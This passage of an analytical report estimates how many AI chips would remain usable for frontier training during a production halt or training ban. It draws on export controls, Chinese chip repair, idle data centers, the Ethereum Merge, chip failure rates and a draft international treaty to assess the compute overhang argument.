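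Staff and suppliers can be harder to recover than machines. Engineers learn from experience how to keep the share of good chips high, and many would find other jobs during a long closure. Machine makers also shrink when orders stop. Lam Research, which depends heavily on memory makers, cut about 7 percent of its workforce in January 2023. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive even in a boom, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). If the equipment suppliers had closed, the wait would be much longer.

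Chipmakers would cancel planned expansion before they closed anything. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and Wei says the schedule for its new Arizona factories depends on the market. In January he said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because investing so much carelessly would be a disaster for the company.

### How long would chip output take to recover?

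The length of the recovery matters because factories now produce chips quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate implies that factories will produce about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than in all earlier years combined.

If a ban covered only frontier training, orders would probably continue because inference keeps growing. Chipmakers might sell more inference chips and fewer training chips, but they would use the same factories. They would have little or no lost output to recover, and would need about half a year to reverse the change in the mix of chips if the designs already existed. The evidence for this case is fairly good, because chips, packaging and memory were all scarce in 2026. If the ban set off a financial crash, though, orders could collapse.

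A collapse in orders would be more serious. TSMC would cut production soon, since it already checks its customers' data centers to make sure its chips don't pile up in storage. Whether other products filled its lines would depend on why orders collapsed. A general slump can remove several groups of buyers at once, as in 2022, when PC and phone sales fell and Ethereum mining, which had used many graphics chips, ended.

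After a slump of a year or so, the first new AI chips could arrive six to nine months after orders resumed, with HBM probably the slowest part. Output might take 12 to 18 months to reach its old level, because other customers would hold some of the capacity under contract. After a slump of several years, that recovery seems more likely to take two to three years, because bonding and packaging machines would have been sold and many engineers would have left. Returning to the growth chipmakers had planned before the collapse would take even longer, because they would have to start building the canceled factories. Past downturns give moderately good evidence about how fast open factories can raise production. The estimates for HBM and packaging are weaker, because neither has gone through a collapse in AI orders.

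Some treaty proposals include a ban on production, and the time needed to recover from one could vary widely with its terms. If the ban covered only AI chips, TSMC would keep its engineers and continue making phone processors with the same technology. Inspectors might seal the HBM bonding machines and CoWoS lines. If the owners could still maintain them, output might recover in about a year. If the treaty required the owners to destroy the machines, new ones would take at least seven to nine months to arrive and more time to install and test, so returning to full output would probably take two years or more.

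A ban that closed every advanced chip factory would do far more damage. TSMC's usual construction times suggest that rebuilding would take three to five years if the makers of lithography machines, chemicals and other supplies were still in business. Those suppliers might not survive a decade-long ban, after which companies would also have to train a new workforce. No government has ever shut down this industry and then allowed it to restart, so these estimates are the least certain of all.

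## What happened to chips in past interruptions?

Nobody has halted frontier AI development worldwide, but owners of AI chips and graphics cards have been through several smaller interruptions since 2022. The US government cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's best chips. Chinese investors built AI data centers that had few customers. The cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped paying people to run graphics cards, and American cloud companies bought AI chips they lacked the electricity to run.

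### Chinese laboratories under US export controls

In September 2022, the US government barred Nvidia from selling China the A100, its main AI chip, and the H100, a successor not yet on the market. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and the government later banned those too. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI and from *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg.

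| Chip | Description | When the US allowed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia's main AI chip from 2020 to 2022 | June 2020 to September 2022 |
| H100 | The A100's successor | Never |
| A800 | An A100 with slower connections to other chips | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | An H100 with slower connections to other chips | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | A much slower relative of the H100 | February 2024 to April 2025, and again from July 2025 |

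While these versions were legal, they made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI chip sales. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024.

Chinese laboratories kept training models on the older chips long after legal sales ended. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the ban on H800s. MiniMax used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model, which came out in June 2025. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s in early work on its reasoning model R1, which it released in January 2025, more than two years after the ban on A100s.

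None of these chips was very old for its job. The H800 had been out for about two and a half years when M1 appeared, less than the median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years. V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. So the Chinese experience is good evidence that laboratories keep their chips when they can't easily replace them, but weaker evidence that very old chips can train the largest models.

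China also never lost its supply completely. Its laboratories could buy H20s and Huawei's chips, rent Nvidia chips in other countries, or buy smuggled ones. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China (Deutscher 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). The US government had agreed a year earlier to allow sales of the H200, though it is unclear how many of these chips Chinese companies have received. Its November 2026 rule on Southeast Asian data centers closed another source.

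The controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese clusters. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. A worldwide factory shutdown would put every laboratory in China's position, except that none would have to compete with rivals whose chips kept improving, as Chinese laboratories did.

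### The Chinese repair trade

By July 2025, around a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing Nvidia AI chips. Two, both in Shenzhen, told Reuters that they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other models. One repaired up to 500 chips a month and the other up to 200. The first had a room for 256 servers where it could test repaired chips under data center conditions. The companies replaced fans and broken parts, and traced faults in circuit boards and memory.

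Industry sources said that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs a repair, and that failures had increased among chips that had run continuously for years. If two to five years is the average time between repairs, between 18 and 39 percent of chips need one each year. That is many times the 1 to 4 percent a year that seems plausible for permanent losses, but many chips can be used again after a repair such as a new fan. The sources were anonymous, and repair companies mainly see broken chips, so their estimate could easily be too pessimistic.

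As a rough check, if all twelve companies repaired 350 chips a month, the average of the two in Shenzhen, they would handle about 50,000 a year. That would be enough to maintain about 180,000 chips if each needed a repair every three and a half years. China probably has more of the older Nvidia chips than that, so either the chips need repairs less often or many owners have them repaired elsewhere.

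The repair prices are more informative. The larger company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per repair, and the smaller one charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. Even when rents hit their low in October 2025, an H100 earned about $8,000 a year after running costs, which would cover a repair in two to four months. Chinese rents may differ, but these earnings are well above the cost of a repair.

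Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces broken chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, and a spokesperson called using them without its support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Owners there use them anyway and have repair shops fix them. Semafor's *Nvidia repair work reveals China smuggling* (2025) takes the demand for H100s and A100s, by then several years old, as a sign that Chinese chipmakers were still some way behind.

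If factories closed everywhere, other owners would have the same reason to repair chips that they now replace. Permanent losses might then be lower than replacement rates in normal times, at least while repairers could still get parts.

### China's empty data centers

Some Chinese companies were paying to keep old chips running while others had too little demand to use their new ones. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data center projects in 2023 and 2024, and that over 150 were operating by early 2025. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarizes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which cited Chinese news reports that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing resources were unused.

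The 80 percent is an upper figure from the Chinese press and applies only to new facilities. There is no matching count of chips. The 80 percent is also separate from the 350 or so projects that weren't yet operating, some of which may never have received any hardware.

Many data center builders had planned to rent chips to companies that wanted to train their own models. DeepSeek then released strong models that anyone could download, and fewer companies saw a reason to train. Demand moved toward inference, but many of the data centers were in regions with cheap electricity, far from the customers.

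Distance alone is a weak explanation, because a signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back, while a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer. Hastily built centers also often lacked the reliable networks, good software and capable operating staff that inference customers need. An experienced developer can switch a cluster to inference within weeks, but a property company that owns GPUs may be unable to do so.

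Prices fell as owners tried to sell their chips. At the peak, an H100 could sell for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on the black market, according to the technology site TechSpot. By March 2025, two struggling projects were selling their surplus GPUs, and a source familiar with them said everyone seemed to be selling and few were buying.

Four months later, Reuters found strong demand for repaired H100s. A busy repair trade can coexist with a buyer's market for some chips, because owners with customers and good data centers could still use more chips while empty data centers had trouble attracting customers. Resale may have moved some GPUs from the empty centers to those owners.

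It is unclear how much of the idle capacity later found customers. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news magazine, argued that the money spent on the centers was not necessarily lost. China's economic planning agency wanted at least 60 percent of the country's data centers online by the end of 2025, and the government has been planning a national network through which centers could sell spare computing power. Huawei's Horinger center shows that a site in Inner Mongolia can be useful if a capable company runs it.

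The Chinese glut most resembles a financial crash that follows overbuilding. A halt in frontier training would be different because it would free some of the best clusters in the world, and the leading developers that run them already have customers for inference.

### The end of Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, people could mine Ethereum's currency, which meant earning it by running a calculation on graphics cards, consumer chips similar to AI chips. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) estimates that roughly 20 million cards were doing this and used 23 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 2.6 gigawatts. On September 15, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, a change known as the Merge, and the cards lost their main use within minutes.

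Most cards could then earn less than $0.50 a day from other currencies, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*. Based on Gregable's figures, the average card used about 3.2 kilowatt-hours a day, so a miner who paid more than 16 cents per kilowatt-hour would have spent more on electricity than such a card earned. Earnings were also still falling. By the switch-off test, most of the cards were no longer worth running for mining.

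Three popular Nvidia cards had already lost about 60 percent of their resale price in the year to August 2022, according to Harper's calculations in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* The August 2021 prices in the table are derived from these percentages, and the average eBay prices come from Tom's Hardware.

| Card | Launch price | August 2021 | August 2022 | September 1–14, 2022 |
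|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $499 | About $1,160 | $463 | $430 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | About $1,660 | $665 | $609 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | About $2,450 | $957 | $897 |

About nine tenths of the 60 percent fall in RTX 3070 and 3080 prices by September only removed the premium that buyers had paid over the launch price during the chip shortage. Just before the Merge, a used RTX 3080 still sold for 87 percent of what Nvidia had charged for a new one two years earlier.

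Miners had plenty of warning about Ethereum's Merge. Developers had proposed the switch in December 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free*, and many miners sold their equipment over the summer of 2022. In the last two weeks before the Merge, the average price of current-generation cards was 6.9 percent lower than in August.

Prices fell further in China, where top-end cards lost almost 40 percent of their price, according to *Graphics Card Prices Tank in China Weeks After Ethereum Merge* (Young, 2022). Cao, in *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'*, describes sellers struggling after two months of steep declines. Harper had forecast a further decline of 25 percent by the end of the year, or 50 percent at worst. Besides the Merge, prices were pushed down by a crash in cryptocurrency prices and the coming release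 of Nvidia's next generation of cards, which would have made the old ones cheaper anyway.

The cards still worked as well as before. AMD's RX 5700 XT had been popular with miners, and its price fell by 21 percent in weeks while the price of Nvidia's RTX 2060 rose slightly. Tom's Hardware found that the RX 5700 XT had become the cheaper of the two on eBay, even though it was about a third faster in games at high settings.

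Nobody has a full account of where 20 million cards went. Harper expected about 16 percent of the equipment to move to other currencies over the long term, and small miners to sell or scrap the rest. Gamers were the obvious buyers, although Young reports that many gamers in China did not want used mining cards. Some large miners moved into other computing. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business mostly on data center GPUs bought for that purpose. Gaming cards were poorly suited to AI work. The original RTX 3080 has 10 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of only about 600 million parameters by the common method.

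AI chips would fare better under a ban on frontier training than these cards did, because more of them already run inference than training. But a ban might give owners less warning, and a used rack is much harder to sell than a graphics card that fits in any gamer's PC.

### Chips waiting for power

In late 2025, Satya Nadella said on a podcast that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said the company's problem was no longer the supply of chips but a lack of "warm shells", which, according to Tom's Hardware, are empty data center buildings with everything in place for the servers, including power. He did not say how many chips there were or how long they had been in inventory.

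In August 2026, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks that month and another $3 billion worth every month after that, according to internal emails described by Sunil (2026) in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*. Some of its data centers had space but no electricity for the racks, so Amazon put the racks in warehouses. One team had no clear forecast of when it could install them.

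If each rack cost $3 million to $4 million and held 72 chips, Amazon would have received 250,000 to 340,000 chips by the end of November. The number in storage is certainly lower, because the emails cover all the racks that were due, and only some went to sites without power. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who called storing finished racks "best business practice".

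Some of the apparent increase in idle chips may also reflect a change in who owns them. Amazon used to take ownership of a rack only when it reached the data center. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Amazon now takes ownership earlier because it fears losing scarce hardware to competitors. Amazon, rather than its suppliers, therefore pays for the time these racks spend waiting.

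The wait could last for some time. Amazon had expected to end its capacity shortage before 2027 and now expects demand to exceed supply in that year too. A Bloomberg column, as relayed by Wallstreetcn, puts AI companies' assets not yet in service at nearly $350 billion, though this sum can't be converted into a number of chips. Morgan Stanley expects US data centers in 2028 to lack about a third of the power that the chips sold by then would need.

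Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, takes a more extreme view. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), he believes that most of the GPUs meant for new data centers are in inventory, and that buyers take years to install them. His best evidence is that Microsoft was running about 2.2 million GPUs, mostly H100s and H200s, with roughly 2 gigawatts of capacity. But that figure doesn't include any GPUs Microsoft had bought but wasn't running.

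Other figures make his view hard to accept for the industry as a whole. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so if installation took a year on average, only a third of the stock, about 6.7 million H100-equivalents, would have been running at the end of the year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five leading developers alone were using about 6.1 million, which would leave only about 0.6 million for advertising, ordinary cloud customers and all of China. This comparison is rough because the 6.1 million figure is partly guesswork. Even if installation takes only three to six months, 20 to 40 percent of the stock was still waiting to run at the end of 2025, although much of that delay is ordinary shipping and installation.

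Storage costs an owner money even if nothing breaks. At the average rate of improvement in AI chips, a chip that spends six months in a warehouse loses about 18 percent of its value as newer ones arrive, or $0.9 billion on a $5 billion delivery. In 2026, scarcity counteracted that loss. The rent for a B200 on Silicon Data's index reached $6.01 an hour in October, 40 percent above its January low, and a Goldman Sachs trader said that even old A100s still rented at good prices. Chips in warehouses can't be rented out, which helps keep rents up for chips that are already running.

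### Scarcity and lost demand

A shortage of chips and a shortage of power can have opposite effects on an old chip. When a Chinese laboratory can't buy a replacement, it repairs the chip it has. When an American cloud company has new chips but no electricity for them, its old chips use power that the new ones need. BloombergNEF has suggested that companies replace old chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's latest, according to Wallstreetcn. Zitron's figures imply that Microsoft had not done this on a large scale by September 2026, since most of its GPUs were still H100s and H200s. But if the power shortage lasts, working chips may leave data centers sooner than they would if new ones were hard to get.

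Lost demand lowered prices in China and on eBay without damaging the hardware. What happens afterward depends on how many other uses the hardware has and who can run it. Mining cards could go to gamers, and a training cluster with a capable operator can switch to inference. The empty Chinese data centers did worse because lower prices didn't make up for a missing network or a lack of experienced staff.

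None of these cases tested how chips hold up in long storage. Amazon's racks had been in warehouses for months at most, and the repaired Chinese chips had worn out through use. The Chinese centers might have provided a test, but there is no public record of how well their chips worked after standing idle.

If demand falls, the greater danger for a developer who wants to resume frontier training may be that owners sell their clusters in pieces. The two struggling Chinese projects were already selling surplus GPUs, and the Ethereum miners sold their cards to many different buyers. A developer would have to find those chips, buy them back and build a new network before training on them. When chips are scarce, owners have an incentive to keep their clusters intact because they earn so much from running them.

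## How much training compute would be left after an interruption, and does its decay weaken the overhang argument?

If factories stopped making AI chips for five years, about 90% of today's chips would probably still work at the end. Developers could use far fewer for frontier training, because many would belong to other companies, be in use for other work or sit in clusters too small for a large run. If the factories kept running, today's chips would become a small part of the total, so their failure rate would hardly matter.

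### A simple estimate

The computing power available for frontier training after an interruption is roughly

starting stock × share still working × share recalled and powered × share suited to frontier training + usable new chips

A chip counts as recalled if one of the leading developers can get it back from customers, tenants or other work. It is suited to frontier training if it is the right kind of chip and is connected to a large enough network. The new chips are those made during the interruption, and developers could recall and use only some of these chips too.

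Suppose production stops at the end of 2026 with a stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents, and 2.5 percent of the working chips fail each year. Then 93 percent still work after three years and 88 percent after five. Suppose also that the leading developers can recall and power 20 percent of the working chips, about the share that frontier research and training used at the end of 2025, and that 60 percent of those are suited to a frontier run. The compute available for the run would then fall from 6.0 million H100-equivalents at the start to 5.6 million after three years and 5.3 million after five. Running the 5.3 million would take about 7 gigawatts.

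No single developer would have all of these chips. Google DeepMind, the largest user, had about a third of the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. A third of 5.3 million is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. If the largest run before the interruption took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's guess for Claude Fable 5.0, the overhang would be about 1.31 orders of magnitude.

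By the same calculation, the overhang was already 1.36 on the first day of the interruption. Five years of chip failures would therefore remove only 0.05, and nearly all of the remaining overhang would predate the interruption. After an interruption, a developer could stop its experiments and put all its chips into one run, but it could also have done this before. If it gave the run only a tenth of its chips for those 100 days, about the share OpenAI gave to final runs in 2024, the run would be only twice the size of the old record.

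A run on 1.8 million H100-equivalents would also have to span several sites, since the largest data center in May 2026 had 760,000. That site alone could perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which would give an overhang of about 0.9.

### How many chips would still work?

Published assumptions about chip failure lead to very different estimates of how much compute would be left. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes one of the highest failure rates, a constant 0.3 a year, so about a quarter of the surviving chips fail each year.

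| Assumption | Still working after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 percent replaced a year, as with Delta's H100s | 98 percent | 96 percent |
| 1 to 4 percent lost a year, the plausible range for heavy use | 88 to 97 percent | 82 to 95 percent |
| Constant failure rate with a mean of nine years | 72 percent | 57 percent |
| *GATE*'s constant rate of 0.3 a year | 41 percent | 22 percent |
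| Epoch AI's normal distribution, new chips | 91 percent | 50 percent |
| Epoch AI's normal distribution, chips already two years old | 51 percent | 9 percent |
| Epoch AI's normal distribution, a realistic mix of ages | 73 percent | 29 percent |

The last row assumes that the stock grew 2.5-fold per year until production stopped, so most of the chips were less than a year old at that point.

The assumptions differ partly because they are based on different events. The 0.82 percent comes from Cui and colleagues' report that staff at Delta replaced two H100s. The nine-year mean comes from GPU-related interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run, many of which did no permanent damage. *GATE* uses the average time to failure on the Titan supercomputer, 2.8 years, as the lifetime of a chip. But it notes that some of Titan's GPUs failed much earlier than expected and that their replacements lasted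 significantly longer. This suggests that Titan's early GPUs were a poor batch and a bad guide to how long other chips last.

How much compute is left also depends on whether chips become more likely to fail as they age. With a constant failure rate, an old chip is no more likely to fail in the next year than a new one. With Epoch AI's normal distribution, failures cluster around five years, so 7 percent of two-year-old chips fail within the next year, compared with half of five-year-old chips. This is why two years of earlier use make such a difference in the table.

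The evidence favors annual losses of 1 to 4 percent, at least for the first five or six years of a chip's life. Epoch AI's distribution implies that only a quarter of chips last six years, but by Goedecke's reading of Titan's records, more than half of its chips lasted that long even in the hottest part of each cabinet's bottom section. The distribution suited the fast-growing stock that Epoch AI was estimating, but it is much less suitable for a stock that has stopped growing.

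Delta's 0.82 percent is probably too low for a heavily used commercial cluster. This report's middle value of 2.5 percent is a judgment, but using either end of the plausible range would change the five-year result by only six or seven percentage points. Temporary faults matter even less, since Delta's GPU servers were available more than 99 percent of the time.

Wear-out could still come later. If chip lifespans followed a normal distribution with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of three, 91 percent of chips that were a year old when production stopped would still work five years later, but only 37 percent would still work after ten. Records of modern chips are too short to rule this out. An estimate for a three- or five-year interruption is therefore much more reliable than one for a ban that lasts decades.

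### Which factor matters most?

The other two shares are harder to estimate, and their ranges in the table are judgments rather than measurements.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working after five years | 82 percent | 88 percent | 95 percent | 1.2 |
| Recalled and powered | 10 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 4 |
| Suited to frontier training | 30 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent | 3 |

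Multiplying the low values gives 1.2 million usable H100-equivalents after five years, and multiplying the high values gives 17 million. Chip failure accounts for very little of this 14-fold difference. It would matter about as much as the other factors only if chips wore out as early as Epoch AI's distribution implies. With 29 percent of chips still working and the other shares at their middle values, 1.7 million H100-equivalents would remain.

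The high value for recalled chips, 40 percent, is slightly more than the share of running chips that the five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The developers could reach 40 percent if they stopped serving most of their customers. A government that treated training as an emergency might take even more chips from advertising and ordinary cloud services. The low value might apply after a financial crash in which owners had sold their clusters in pieces or lost their power contracts.

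A crash would not necessarily take most chips out of service. Goedecke expects AI companies that can't afford new hardware to keep running H100s, or even A100s, for six years or longer if inference is still profitable. The chips would then stay installed in data centers with power and staff. Returning them to training would be easier than if they were in warehouses, though continued use would add some wear.

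A production halt could also make it harder to return chips to training by raising their rents. If demand for inference kept growing while the stock of chips stayed fixed, rents would rise, and each chip moved to training would cost its user more in lost sales. The number of working chips would hardly change, but fewer developers could afford to train on a large share of them.

The share of the stock suited to frontier training depends heavily on how well developers can link distant clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better distributed training to let many small or medium-sized sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, jointly carry out a large run. They raise this as a way to evade a treaty, but it would also help a developer who legally resumed training with scattered old chips. If distributed training worked well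 at that scale, most of the stock's general-purpose chips might be suited to a frontier run, even without new large clusters.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a safeguard that would have the opposite effect. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could then answer users' requests, which need little traffic between groups, but could not efficiently share the much larger updates exchanged in training. While such limits were in force, almost none of the chips would be suited to a frontier run, even if they all worked. Developers could restore the fast connections after the treaty ended if the network equipment was still there or they could buy more.

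### What if factories keep making chips?

New chips, the final term of the estimate, can add more compute than all the old ones provide. The next table shows the total working stock under different levels of production, starting from 50 million H100-equivalents. It assumes output of 30 million in 2026 and, except in the last row, an annual loss of 2.5 percent of working chips. The last column shows how much the overhang changes if developers can use the same share of the stock as before.

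| Production during the interruption | Stock after three years | Stock after five years | Old chips' share after five years | Change in overhang after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 million | 44 million | 100 percent | −0.05 |
| A tenth of 2026 output | 55 million | 58 million | 76 percent | +0.07 |
| Same output as in 2026 | 133 million | 185 million | 24 percent | +0.57 |
| Same spending as in 2026, with chips improving by 49 percent a year | 250 million | 600 million | 7 percent | +1.1 |
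| Total stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 780 million | 4.9 billion | 1 percent | +2.0 |

In the last case, old chips make up about 6 percent of the stock after three years and 1 percent after five. If all of them failed in the fifth year, the overhang would still have grown almost exactly 100-fold. Old chips' share of computing power also shrinks in normal times. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to supply less than half of the total around four years after their introduction.

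The 2.5-fold rate is illustrative and probably could not last five years. At today's efficiency, 4.9 billion H100-equivalents would need about 6.5 terawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Even if chips became five times as efficient, they would need 1.3 terawatts, more than a third of the electricity the world now generates. The cases with flat output or flat spending are more believable for a long ban, and they still make the overhang several times larger.

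A complete production halt changes the effect of obsolescence. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of proposed data centers in space, combines failure and obsolescence in one formula. Compared with the newest chips on the same power, the output of a batch of chips after t years has fallen to

e^(−(λ + g)t)

where λ is the rate of permanent failure and g is the rate at which the newest chips gain performance per watt. If 2.5 percent of chips fail each year and new chips become 40 percent more efficient, a five-year-old batch does 16 percent as much work as new chips would do on the same power. If no better chips appear, g is zero and the figure is 88 percent.

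In both cases, the old batch still does 88 percent as much work as when it was new. The cases differ in what else its owner could do with the power. Obsolescence therefore does not belong in the estimate of the old stock, and subtracting a yearly rate of price decline from that estimate would be a mistake.

When production resumed, the amount of training possible would at first depend mainly on how many old chips still worked, because output might take years to recover. Even at the full 2026 rate, factories would need about a year and a half to match the 44 million old chips still working. Physical decay therefore matters most in the first year or two after production resumes, though it would probably have removed only about an eighth of the stock.

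### Does chip failure answer the overhang argument?

People who worry about overhangs usually imagine a ban on large training runs during which hardware keeps improving. They are right that, in that case, the failure of old chips would do almost nothing to prevent a jump in the size of training runs. But some of them overestimate how much better chips alone would add to that jump. At the 49 percent yearly improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a given budget would buy 3.3 times as much computation after three years, whereas one participant in an online debate about pauses assumed it would buy 64 times as much.

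Most of the growth in the 2.5-fold case comes from rising spending. If each dollar buys 49 percent more computation every year, spending on chips must grow by about 68 percent a year for output to grow 2.5-fold. The size of the overhang thus depends on whether companies would keep increasing their spending on chips they could not use for frontier training.

Some defenders of a pause argue that demand for chips depends on the prospect of training better models. They say a ban would reduce investment in chip design, factories and data centers, and fewer people would enter the field, so the industry would not suddenly catch up when the ban ended. Critics reply that companies would still want chips for inference, and that graphics chips had large markets before today's AI laboratories existed.

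The estimate supports the critics if frontier training is the only use that stops. Research and training use about a fifth of running chips. If orders fell by that share from their 2026 level and then stayed flat, the stock would still reach 157 million H100-equivalents after five years, compared with 185 million without the fall. The overhang would grow by 0.50 instead of 0.57.

Defenders of a pause have a better case if spending on inference also depends on the expectation of new models. But chip orders would have to fall almost to zero before the stock began to shrink. If 2.5 percent of chips fail each year, replacing the first year's losses would take 1.25 million new H100-equivalents, or about two weeks of production in 2026. The demand argument therefore gives good reason to expect a smaller overhang than current trends suggest, but little reason to expect none.

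The effect of an overhang also depends on how fast developers could use the extra computing power. After a ban, they would need to run experiments, rebuild teams and connect clusters, partly in sequence, and a large stock of chips would shorten only some of these tasks. If using up the overhang took years, progress might never jump the way opponents of a pause fear.

Heninger's historical work bears more on the overhang argument than on the number of chips left. He found no clear overhangs in other technologies, apart from a partial and short-lived one in land speed records. The US Navy is another possible exception, because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warship construction between the wars and the navy then grew enormously during the Second World War. But the war itself would have driven most of that growth. The growth also came mainly from new ships, which makes it more like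 reopening chip factories than switching old chips back on.

These cases make a sudden jump less likely than it would seem from counting chips alone. They are less useful for judging whether computing power would build up, because few technologies have a stock of general-purpose machines that other customers keep buying and improving during a ban. Heninger's separate argument, that a ban would slow improvement in AI chips, fits the estimate well. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips stopped improving, the overhang would grow about half as much over five years as it would if chips kept improving.

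Algorithmic progress could matter more than chip failures in any of these cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical rate at which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, one year of progress would make up for losing two thirds of the chips.

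### Chip lifetimes in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on better algorithms. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility under inspection. The chips could keep running existing models, but inspectors could order them switched off if they could not reliably check what the chips were doing.

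Production would continue under the draft as long as inspectors could track every new chip. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap yearly output at a level that allowed the "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". If tracking chips or preventing smuggling proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, also treats a production halt as a last resort. It judges that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. A ban could therefore stop nearly all production, at least of the most advanced chips.

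In their draft, Scher and colleagues treat chip lifetimes in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They propose looser rules for selling chips than for selling chipmaking machines, partly because "the lifecycle of AI chips is typically only a few years". But they also count a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

During the boom, chips have stayed in frontier training for only a few years, but they could threaten a treaty for longer. If a country imported chips and left the agreement five years later, 82 to 95 percent of them would probably still work. With few new chips on the market, they would also not be far behind the newest ones. Scher and colleagues are right to be stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips, since a factory can keep producing chips after the country leaves, but short chip lifetimes add little to that argument.

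The rule on broken chips is sensible because broken chips can often be repaired, as the Chinese repair trade shows, and because owners could hide working chips by reporting them as broken. It would inflate the official count, but only by about 14 percent after five years at the middle failure rate. The draft also forbids owners from salvaging or reselling parts from broken chips without permission. If inspectors rarely gave permission, owners would lose a cheap source of spares and more servers would go out of use.

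The production cap is the larger danger, although it is meant only to let owners replace aging hardware. Suppose the council took "a few years" to mean four and let factories replace a quarter of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents each year. That would add 12.5 million a year, ten times as many as would fail at the middle failure rate. If owners kept their old chips, the stock would double to about 103 million in five years.

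The council could prevent this by allowing a new chip only after inspectors had certified that an old one had been destroyed. It would also have to measure both in H100-equivalents. Otherwise an owner could replace an H100 with a chip several times as fast, which would raise total compute without changing the number of chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting any chips exist could leave too little time to stop a country that broke the agreement. They estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Waiting for the chips to fail instead would be very slow. At a constant loss of 2.5 percent a year, the stock would take about 90 years to fall by 90 percent, and at 4 percent, more than 50. Chips would probably begin to wear out well before then, but nobody knows when.

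Even a small hidden stock could matter. Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A government that hid 100,000 H100s would still have about 88,000 working after five years at the middle failure rate. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, would take 33 days on the remaining chips, compared with 29 days on the original 100,000.
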